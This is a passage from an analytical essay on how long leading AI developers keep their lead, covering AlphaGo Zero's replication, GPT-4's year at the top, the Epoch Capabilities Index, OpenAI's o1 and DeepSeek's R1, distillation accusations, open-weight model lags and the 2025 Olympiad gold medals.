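Hanson also proposed a test that could change his mind. If machine learning is unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should matter far more than the rest and be cited far more. He took the idea from a paper in *Science*, which reported that the distribution of citations is nearly the same in most fields once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. A field with unusually large advances ought to depart from that pattern. Hanson predicted that recent machine learning would not depart from it by much.

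A week or two after publishing the proposal, Hanson added a note about its main weakness. Citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. If the best paper of the year always gets 1,000 citations and the second-best always gets 500, the counts will look the same whether the best paper is slightly better or a hundred times better. Hanson thought this would be a surprising coincidence and wanted evidence that fields differ in lumpiness before he believed it.

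The similarity in citation inequality across fields may be less surprising than Hanson thought. The *Science* paper also observes that researchers are more likely to cite a paper that already has many citations. If researchers in every field do this, citations could be about as unequal in one field as in another, even if the underlying advances were more unequal in some fields than in others. In the 2019 interview, Hanson allowed that lumpiness might vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense".

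*Lumpiness*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, raises a different problem. Capability might jump even if no single insight is large, because small insights could add up for years with little visible effect until one of them completes a working system. A reader of Hanson's proposal gave the example of the atomic bomb, where many of the improvements produced no explosion on their own but together produced one of 22 kilotons. In such a case, citations would show a normal mixture of contributions, but one project could still be the first to combine them.

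Nobody seems to have run the exact test Hanson proposed. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) comes closest. It compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, and finds that citations are more unequal among the AI papers in every discipline it examines. The top 20 per cent of AI papers receive about 80 per cent of the citations, and the top half receive 95 per cent. This is some evidence against Hanson's prediction, but these papers apply AI to other sciences rather than advance machine learning itself.

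The figures are also unremarkable for computer science. Well before the recent boom in AI, *The skewness of computer science* (2009) found that the top half of journal articles received 95 per cent of the citations. Citations to conference papers were even more unequal, with the top 3 per cent of papers receiving more than half. Since machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, a careless comparison with fields where most work appears in journals would make machine learning look lumpy whether or not it is.

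### Who copied AlphaGo Zero, and how fast

DeepMind showed little interest in keeping its lead. When it retired AlphaGo from competition in May, DeepMind (2017) promised a paper on its latest methods and hoped other developers would use them to build strong programs. It published the method in October but withheld the code and the trained network. Tanksley and Wunsch estimate that releasing these would have made replication cheaper by several orders of magnitude.

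Some rivals were already strong. Caixin Global's *Tencent Throws Computing Muscle Into Go* (2017) reports that Fine Art, a program the Chinese internet company Tencent had started less than a year earlier, beat the Japanese program DeepZenGo in the final of a computer Go tournament in Tokyo that March. According to the American Go Association, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in May that both programs had reached about the top professional rank with techniques similar to AlphaGo's.

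On 17 January 2018, three months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, Tencent's Go program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, one of the world's best players, after giving him a two-stone head start. The International Go Federation reports that after an upgrade a week earlier, Fine Art had won 30 of 34 games against professionals with the same head start. Tencent kept Fine Art private, so it is hard to tell how much the upgrade drew on DeepMind's paper. The company did release another program, PhoenixGo, which *Learning to Play* (2026) describes as based on AlphaGo Zero's design.

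Volunteers began Leela Zero, a public copy of AlphaGo Zero, before the end of 2017. They could write the program from the paper, but they lacked the trained network. The developers estimated that recomputing the network on ordinary hardware would take 1,700 years, so they asked people to donate time on home computers. A sister project for chess beat its first grandmaster in April 2018 and was level with the best conventional programs by February 2019.

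Facebook had more computers. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, say that their team started work early in 2018 and released its program and trained network on 2 May. By then the program had won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, a record it later extended to 20 out of 20. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, described a second model, which took nine days to train to a superhuman level on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs). The team had to guess several settings that DeepMind's papers left out.

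The table compares these programs with KataGo, which Wu built at the trading firm Jane Street and described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). One GPU-year is the work one GPU does in a year. TPUs are different chips, so GPU and TPU figures are only roughly comparable.

| Program | Public by | Computing used in training | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller version | October 2017 | Undisclosed | Won 100–0 against the program that beat Lee Sedol |
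| AlphaZero | December 2017 | 41 TPU-years | Matched the smaller AlphaGo Zero after eight hours |
| Leela Zero | Late 2017 | Donated by volunteers | Strongest public program by April 2018 |
| ELF OpenGo, first model | May 2018 | Undisclosed | Won 980–18 against Leela Zero |
| ELF OpenGo, second model | February 2019 | 74 GPU-years | About 150 Elo points above the first model |
| KataGo | 2019 | 1.4 GPU-years | Stronger than ELF OpenGo's second model |

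Facebook's replication took about four months of work and ended six and a half months after DeepMind's paper. Neither figure measures the full gap between the two developers, because DeepMind had most of the new method working in Master by January 2017, 16 months before Facebook's release. Facebook also may not have caught up completely. Tian and colleagues call their second model "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's smaller networks, but they don't claim that it matches the DeepMind version that trained for 40 days. Outsiders could not compare the programs by playing them against each other, because DeepMind never released its own.

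Yudkowsky had suggested that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason would be Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both. Facebook used chips that anyone could buy and learned the method largely from papers, so neither the chips nor the expertise would stop a rich company. The amount of computing required did stop almost everybody else, but only for a year or so.

KataGo removed much of that barrier, using about one-fiftieth of the computing that Facebook had used. Wu attributes the saving to several improvements of similar size, the pattern Hanson expects. Some used knowledge of Go. For example, KataGo learned to predict who would own each point at the end of the game as well as who would win. It still learned without human games, as Yudkowsky would expect, but understanding Go helped Wu design the training.

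Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how often large advances happen, but both think a large advance could put one team far ahead. AlphaGo Zero was a large advance by most standards, and it kept DeepMind clearly ahead for perhaps a year. That is weak evidence about a company that wants to stay ahead, because DeepMind showed its rivals how to catch up by publishing its method. The nine months before publication, when DeepMind already had Master, are more informative. No rival publicly showed comparable strength during that time, and the wins by Tencent's Fine Art with a two-stone handicap came three months after publication. Publishing probably shortened the lead, though Tencent was improving quickly anyway.

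DeepMind also couldn't use its lead to get further ahead. A program that plays Go can't write better software or design chips, and DeepMind had already retired AlphaGo from competition.

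## GPT-4: a lead that lasted a year

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Unlike DeepMind with AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI sold access to its model, kept the method secret and went on competing. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, nobody released a better model for almost a year, and no model since has led for even a third as long.

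### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI ranks models by its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one number. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models fail nearly everything on it and later ones get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to join benchmarks of different difficulty. They give each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and assume that

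score = σ(*a* · (*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer then finds the values that best fit the known results, which in the original study were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they did take.

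The index now covers more than 50 benchmarks. Epoch AI requires at least four results for each model and sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. When the index began, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. Epoch recalculates all the scores as new results arrive, so older scores shift a little.

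Ho and colleagues admit that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks.

How many months a lead in points represents depends on how fast the best score is rising. Epoch AI found that the best score among conventional language models rose by about 6 points a year. It has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A 7-point gap therefore equals about 14 months of progress at the old rate and six months at the new one.

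The conversion from points to months is rough. Tech Jacks Solutions reports an Epoch estimate that equates 8 points with about four months, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven. The conversion also gives only a backward-looking lag. *How far behind are open models?* explains that we can measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, but not how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. For GPT-4 we know both, because its rivals have caught up.

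### Seven weeks per model, several months per company

GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at 98 days. Epoch counts 17 leading models after GPT-4, through June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead "changed hands" 17 times, but in many of those changes OpenAI replaced its own model. The data Epoch used in September 2026 also include 17 leading models after GPT-4, but the leading company changed only nine times.

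| Company with the top-scoring model | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Still first on 1 September |

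Between the release of Claude 3 Opus and June 2026, OpenAI had the top model about four-fifths of the time. Three of its leads in that period lasted six or seven months.

Recent changes show that the lead can be very narrow. ProPakistani reports that Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with 161 points to 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic's first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points in the version of the index behind Epoch's count of 17, but Fable 5 is ahead by 0.8 in the September version. SentiSense's *GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than Anthropic's best, not smarter* reports that OpenAI regained the lead by a wider margin that month, when GPT-6 Astra scored 169 against a previous best of 163.

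### Why GPT-4 was hard to match

GPT-4's long lead did not begin with a very large jump. In an earlier version of its index that includes some older models, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 about 126 points and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, about 119. At 6 points a year, a seven-point gain would take 14 months. GPT-4 came out four to twelve months after GPT-3.5, depending on which version of GPT-3.5 one counts, so it was roughly two to ten months ahead of that pace. The jump was therefore worth less than a year on AI Impacts' measure. Scores for models this old are uncertain, but the jump was surely far smaller than the atomic bomb's.

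GPT-4 took far more computing to train than most of its competitors. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about eight times its more speculative estimate for GPT-3.5. Falcon-180B, a large model that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released six months after GPT-4, took less than a fifth as many operations as GPT-4 and scored about 14 points lower.

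Nvidia's A100, a common training chip at the time, can perform at most 312 trillion such operations a second. At 40 per cent of that rate, training would have taken 20,000 chips more than three months. Few companies could have assembled that many in 2023. Google was one of them, since it designs its own chips and had trained very large models before. Yet the best model it released that spring, PaLM 2, scored only 115. A chip shortage may explain why start-ups fell behind, but it is a poor explanation for why Google did.

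Secrecy probably lengthened the lead too. OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety, so rivals had to work these out for themselves. They knew the general approach, because Google researchers had published the basic design of modern language models in 2017, and DeepMind had published advice in 2022 on how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data. GPT-4 also showed them that a larger training run was worth paying for. It's hard to say how many months the secrecy added, because nobody published a comparable method that year.

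GPT-4 also stayed in first place because OpenAI didn't release anything better. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's November 2023 update, scored 126, the same as the original. If the update had been clearly stronger, GPT-4 would have lost first place after eight months, but OpenAI's lead over other companies would have lasted longer.

### How rivals reached the same level

The September data give a date for each company's first model with at least GPT-4's score.

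| Company | Model | Score | Released | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | February 2024 | 11½ |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 127.2 | May 2024 | 14 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | 129.0 | July 2024 | 16 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 127.5 | July 2024 | 16 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B | 129.1 | September 2024 | 18 |

Both of the earliest dates are uncertain. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, while the 90 per cent confidence interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader and says several leads would be somewhat longer if it required statistical significance. Google may have caught up sooner than the table shows. In December 2023 it announced Gemini Ultra, which it said beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks, but the index has no score for that model.

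There is little public evidence that Anthropic or Google copied GPT-4 itself. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they took general know-how about training large models, but this did not include GPT-4's recipe because they left well before OpenAI trained it.

Other developers trained models on OpenAI's outputs, with modest results at first. In spring 2023, university researchers made Vicuna by training Meta's LLaMA-13B on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Vicuna scored 94, lower than LLaMA-13B's 100. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the training may not have made the model worse, but the model was still nowhere near GPT-4.

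The evidence that rivals reached the same scale on their own is better, though incomplete. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1-405B, nearly twice Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Anthropic and Google have not published figures for Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Epoch estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a year after Claude 3 Opus, used about 1.5 times as much computing as GPT-4.

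Developers who caught up later needed less computing. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B with a little over a third of GPT-4's computing, and it scored 3 points higher. Wu's KataGo achieved a similar reduction in Go through better methods. Alibaba's reduction might have come from better methods, better data or training on other models' outputs, and the compute estimate doesn't show which.

### Are leads really getting shorter?

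The fall from a year at the top to seven weeks has two obvious explanations. Rivals may be copying or rediscovering advances faster. Or companies may be releasing small improvements more often, so that the top model changes frequently while the companies stay about level.

One way to test the first explanation is to measure how long each OpenAI model led before another company matched its score, ignoring OpenAI's replacements of its own models. In the September data, twelve OpenAI models took the lead after GPT-4. Rivals matched them after a median of about 100 days and never took more than 216, compared with 352 for GPT-4. Replication has become faster, but it typically takes twice as long as the seven-week figure. Rivals took longest to match o3, released in April 2025. None scored higher until Google's Gemini 3 Pro that November, although Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came within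 0.2 points in July.

Much of the change is due to faster progress across the field. In July 2023, GPT-4 led Anthropic's Claude 2 by 6.7 points, and Anthropic took another seven months to close the gap. When o1 appeared in December 2024, it had a slightly larger lead of 7.5 points over the best model from any other company, but Google passed it in a little over three months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the acceleration may be weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Leads on such tasks may have shortened less.

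The second explanation is right about the releases. Eight of the 17 changes were from one OpenAI model to another, and some were tiny. GPT-5 Pro, for example, replaced GPT-5 with a gain of 0.3 points. The explanation is less accurate about the companies being level, because OpenAI was first so much of the time, but they were at least close. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten best models, which included some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other on the study's original scale. That gap equals a little over four months of progress at the rate they measured.

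### The models nobody outside could test

All these figures compare only released models, and companies choose what to release and when. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until the following April. Google took first place in between with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI regained it 22 days later by releasing o3. OpenAI may well have had the stronger model throughout, unless Google was also holding something back. Similarly, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, too soon to have trained a new frontier model from scratch in response.

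A company that waits longer between training and release looks further behind than it is. OpenAI said it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it and 18 months before Claude 3 Opus came out. OpenAI was about 16 months ahead if Anthropic released its model two months after training it, or about 11 months ahead if Anthropic also waited seven months.

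## OpenAI's o1: a new method copied within months

OpenAI's next large advance after GPT-4 came mainly from a new training method. On 12 September 2024 the company released o1-preview, an early version of o1, but kept the method secret and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. A little over four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released a comparable model called R1 and published an account of its training.

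### What was new

Language models had normally started their answers straight away. Users had known since 2022 that a model often does better when asked to think step by step, and Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as a specialised extension of that trick. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that o1 learned to reason productively through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

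OpenAI did not publish the details of its method, but other laboratories have since described their own versions. The model writes out long attempts at a problem, a computer checks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Over many rounds, the model learns to check its work and to try another approach when it gets stuck. The method suits mathematics and programming because a computer can easily check the answers.

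OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think before answering. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 scored among the country's top 500 students. In the forum discussion *OpenAI o1*, an outside tester reported that o1-preview scored 87.1 on 436 word puzzles from the New York Times, compared with 26.5 for GPT-4o, the best earlier model.

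OpenAI showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full version. Another participant in the forum discussion admitted to being "pretty confused about what they did exactly".

### A modest jump and a faster trend

Epoch AI's 2026 study of acceleration found that, on three of four measures of capability, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, then checked how well each curve predicted later models. On those three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allow only five attempts, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before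 o1. Laboratories also began using more computing power for each answer at about the time reasoning models appeared, so the new training method may not explain all of the change.

Epoch AI's scores give a rough estimate that o1 was less than a year ahead of the existing trend, as GPT-4 had been. The best model before o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130 in June 2024. At the old rate of 6 points a year, the top score would have reached about 131.4 by September. Instead, o1-preview scored 135.8, roughly nine months ahead of the trend, and the smaller o1-mini scored 136.6, roughly ten months ahead. By February 2025, one of Google's conventional models had reached o1-preview's score. The faster trend mattered more than the jump, because a rate of 14 points a year instead of 6 adds an extra 8 points every year.

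### Four months to R1

DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview, and Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, previewed one about a week later. The scores below are from Epoch AI and don't cover either preview.

| Date | Developer | Model | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview | 135.8 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | None |
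| Late November 2024 | Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | None |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | o1, full version | 142.7 |
| December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 136.2 (January version) |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | 139.7 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 |
| March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 |

DeepSeek's R1 beat o1-preview 130 days after OpenAI released that model. DeepSeek reported that R1 was about level with the full o1. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* reproduces three results from DeepSeek's comparison.

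| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |

The AIME result is a tie, since a gap of 0.6 percentage points on 30 questions is less than one question. DeepSeek's paper also reported that o1 scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with 75.7 per cent against 71.5 per cent for DeepSeek's model.

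The gap was wider in later tests. R1 is 3 points below the full o1 on the ECI. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), combines several benchmarks from that period into a score out of 100 and puts R1 12.1 points behind. On that score, DeepSeek closed the gap with its improved R1 in May 2025. On the ECI, no open-weight model matched the full o1 until Alibaba released one in July 2025, seven months after o1.

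In the first section's worked example, the gap that remains after copying equals the replication time multiplied by the speed-up. Here, 4.3 months at an extra 8 points a year gives 2.9 points, almost exactly the gap between R1 and the full o1. A match this close is partly luck, because each score could easily be wrong by a point or more. But the mechanism is plausible, since OpenAI had spent those four months improving its model with the new method.

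### How rivals learned the method

Rivals learned from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning worked and that more of it kept helping. OpenAI also included a few complete examples of the reasoning, which showed rivals what to aim for. This probably helped them a lot, as the atomic explosions over Japan had helped Soviet physicists. But it can't fully explain how quickly they followed, because ten weeks is very little time to build such a model from nothing. DeepSeek and Alibaba had probably started earlier.

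Competitors could draw on plenty of published research. Cloutier and colleagues mention an OpenAI paper on rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning, and say that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering. DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Its R1 paper then supplied most of what was missing, including the finding that simple rewards for correct final answers were enough. Within a week, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had reproduced the effect in a very small model.

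Staff moves explain little of this first wave. There is no public evidence that members of the o1 team joined DeepSeek before R1. In summer 2025, Meta hired several researchers who had worked on o1. Meta's best model in April 2025 matched the level OpenAI had reached about seven months earlier, and its April 2026 model was less than five months behind the frontier. The new staff may have helped, but Meta was also spending heavily on computing, and by then methods for training reasoning models were public.

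The role of distillation is harder to judge. Because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, a rival could collect its answers but not the reasoning behind them, which is the most useful part to train on. In an experiment by DeepSeek, a mid-sized Alibaba model scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024 after training on R1's written-out reasoning, but only 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. This suggests that a developer that can see a stronger model's reasoning can skip much of the work.

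OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later told the reviewers of its paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that R1's base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the companies did collect and train on these exchanges, they would have had far more data than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

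Followers certainly have a motive to distil leading models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, combined. But evidence that a company collected a rival's outputs doesn't show how much those outputs improved its model. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) suggests a test in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. American companies use safety filters to block dangerous outputs, such as working cyberattacks, so rivals can't easily distil those skills. Models that owe a lot to distillation should therefore be unusually weak at them.

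Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, fits this pattern. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. This is weak evidence for distillation, because writing such attacks is long and difficult work, and a developer with less computing power might fall behind at it even without distillation.

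Theft probably played no part in the copying of o1. Nobody has produced evidence that a rival stole the model, and other researchers have succeeded with DeepSeek's published method, so theft is not needed to explain the copying. Theft does happen in the industry. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI supercomputers to benefit firms in China.

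### How far behind followers are now

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated the gap at three months. Most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese, but estimates of the lag for China as a whole are usually higher. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. That average includes the long period before a Chinese model matched GPT-4.

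The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

Results also depend a good deal on the tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) focused on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry, writing for Epoch AI, did the same in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

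| Source | Follower | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Chosen by CAISI | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, summer 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 2 months |

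Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on several benchmarks, which Axios took as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. But those benchmarks mostly tested other skills, and K3 did poorly on the government bodies' hacking tests, so its release is weak evidence against Amodei's estimate.

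Some claims that the gap has closed are about capability, not time. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the American lead had "effectively closed" because Anthropic's top model was only 2.7 per cent ahead. A lead that small in score can still amount to several months.

### Looking back and looking forward

Each lag in the table measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, whereas the lead in time is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. If progress is smooth, the lag is the gap in points divided by the leader's past speed, and the lead is the same gap divided by the follower's future speed. For example, if the gap is 7 points, the leader has been gaining 14 points a year and the follower will gain 10 a year, the lag is six months and the lead is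 a little over eight months.

If the leader jumps 7 points tomorrow, the backward-looking lag doesn't change, because the date when the leader reached the follower's current level is still the same. But a follower that gains 14 points a year now needs six more months to catch up. The usual figures measure the backward-looking lag, so we can't use them to tell whether a leader has just pulled away.

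For older models, we can measure how long followers took to catch up. The table shows when an open-weight model first matched each OpenAI model on Epoch AI's scores.

| OpenAI model | Released | First open-weight match | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1-405B | 16 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |
| o1, full version | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7 |
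| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7 |

In some of these cases, a follower had nearly caught up earlier. DeepSeek, for example, came within 0.6 points of o3 almost two months before Kimi K2.5 passed it. Even so, followers have recently needed seven to nine months to catch up, about twice Epoch's backward-looking average of three to four. The figures differ partly because followers release strong models only occasionally, and each new one tends to pass several older models at once. Epoch takes the backward-looking measure on the day of such a release, when the follower is closest to the leader, and counts from the newest model the follower has matched.

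Forecasts of the forward-looking lag are much less certain. In July 2026 scaling01 extended the trend for Moonshot and predicted that it would match Mythos Preview around 23 December. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected organisations that April. According to Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rated about equal to Mythos Preview, by 4 November. Moonshot may have beaten the forecast by seven weeks, or the Artificial Analysis index may score its models higher relative to rivals than the ECI does.

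### Does catch-up time halve with each generation?

Cloutier and colleagues divide recent AI into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. They measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era, and conclude that the time halves from one era to the next. In the scaling era, GPT-3.5 Turbo had been out for about 17 months when Llama 3.1-405B passed it. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek matched o1 in 8.5 months, counted from the release of o1-preview. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

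The fall in catch-up time from the first era to the second is large, and Epoch AI's scores support it. The second halving depends on the choice of model. Cloutier and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own benchmarks. Followers took six months to match GPT-5.2, which is less than 8.5 months but more than half of it. On the ECI, they took just over seven months, as long as they had taken to catch the full o1.

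Comparing against the first model of each era also makes followers look faster, since that model is usually the easiest to match. R1 matched o1-preview in four months, but by then OpenAI had released the full o1 and announced o3, which open-weight developers took nine months to match. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest at the time of R1 and has grown since. Followers may be getting faster at copying a new method while the leaders use it to move further ahead.

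The gap may also be wider than most benchmarks suggest, because developers can train for the kinds of question in a public test, and some of the questions may end up in their training data. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI found the same pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro was one percentage point behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the public GPQA Diamond benchmark, but 16 points behind on an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages.

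Part of that difference could come from the testing. Evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep test questions private, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap. However, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check its set-up.

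SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their combined benchmark measure. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this preference partly to Anthropic's better tools, but largely to the difference between benchmarks and real work.

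## Mathematical breakthroughs that reached two groups at nearly the same time

DeepSeek had probably started on its reasoning model before OpenAI announced o1. Rivals already working on the same problem may not need to copy each other. Mathematics is a good place to look for such cases, because a group either has a proof or doesn't, and we often know the day it found one. In July 2025 and again in autumn 2026, two groups using AI reached a mathematical milestone within days or weeks of each other.

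### Two gold medals in July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems over two days, each worth up to seven points. In 2025 a gold medal required 35 of the 42 points, and 67 of the 630 contestants won one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its AI system had scored 35.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 19 July 2025 | 21 July 2025 |
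| System | An unreleased reasoning model | An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think |
| Graders | Three former medallists, whom OpenAI recruited | The contest's own graders |
| Method, as far as known | General reinforcement learning and much more computing per answer | Reinforcement learning on long proofs, several lines of thought at once, and a collection of good solutions and hints |

Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. They solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. The identical scores don't show that the systems were equally capable, because the sixth problem was much harder than the rest, and systems of quite different ability could have got stuck there.

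The dates are also weak evidence that the two laboratories reached this level at the same time. The Olympiad takes place once a year, so two laboratories that became good enough at any time since the previous July would show it in the same week. DeepMind had missed gold by one point in 2024, with systems that needed up to three days for some problems. One company may have been months ahead of the other without outsiders noticing. The two-day gap between the announcements had more to do with courtesy than with mathematical ability, since DeepMind said it had waited because the organisers asked AI companies to let the students celebrate first.

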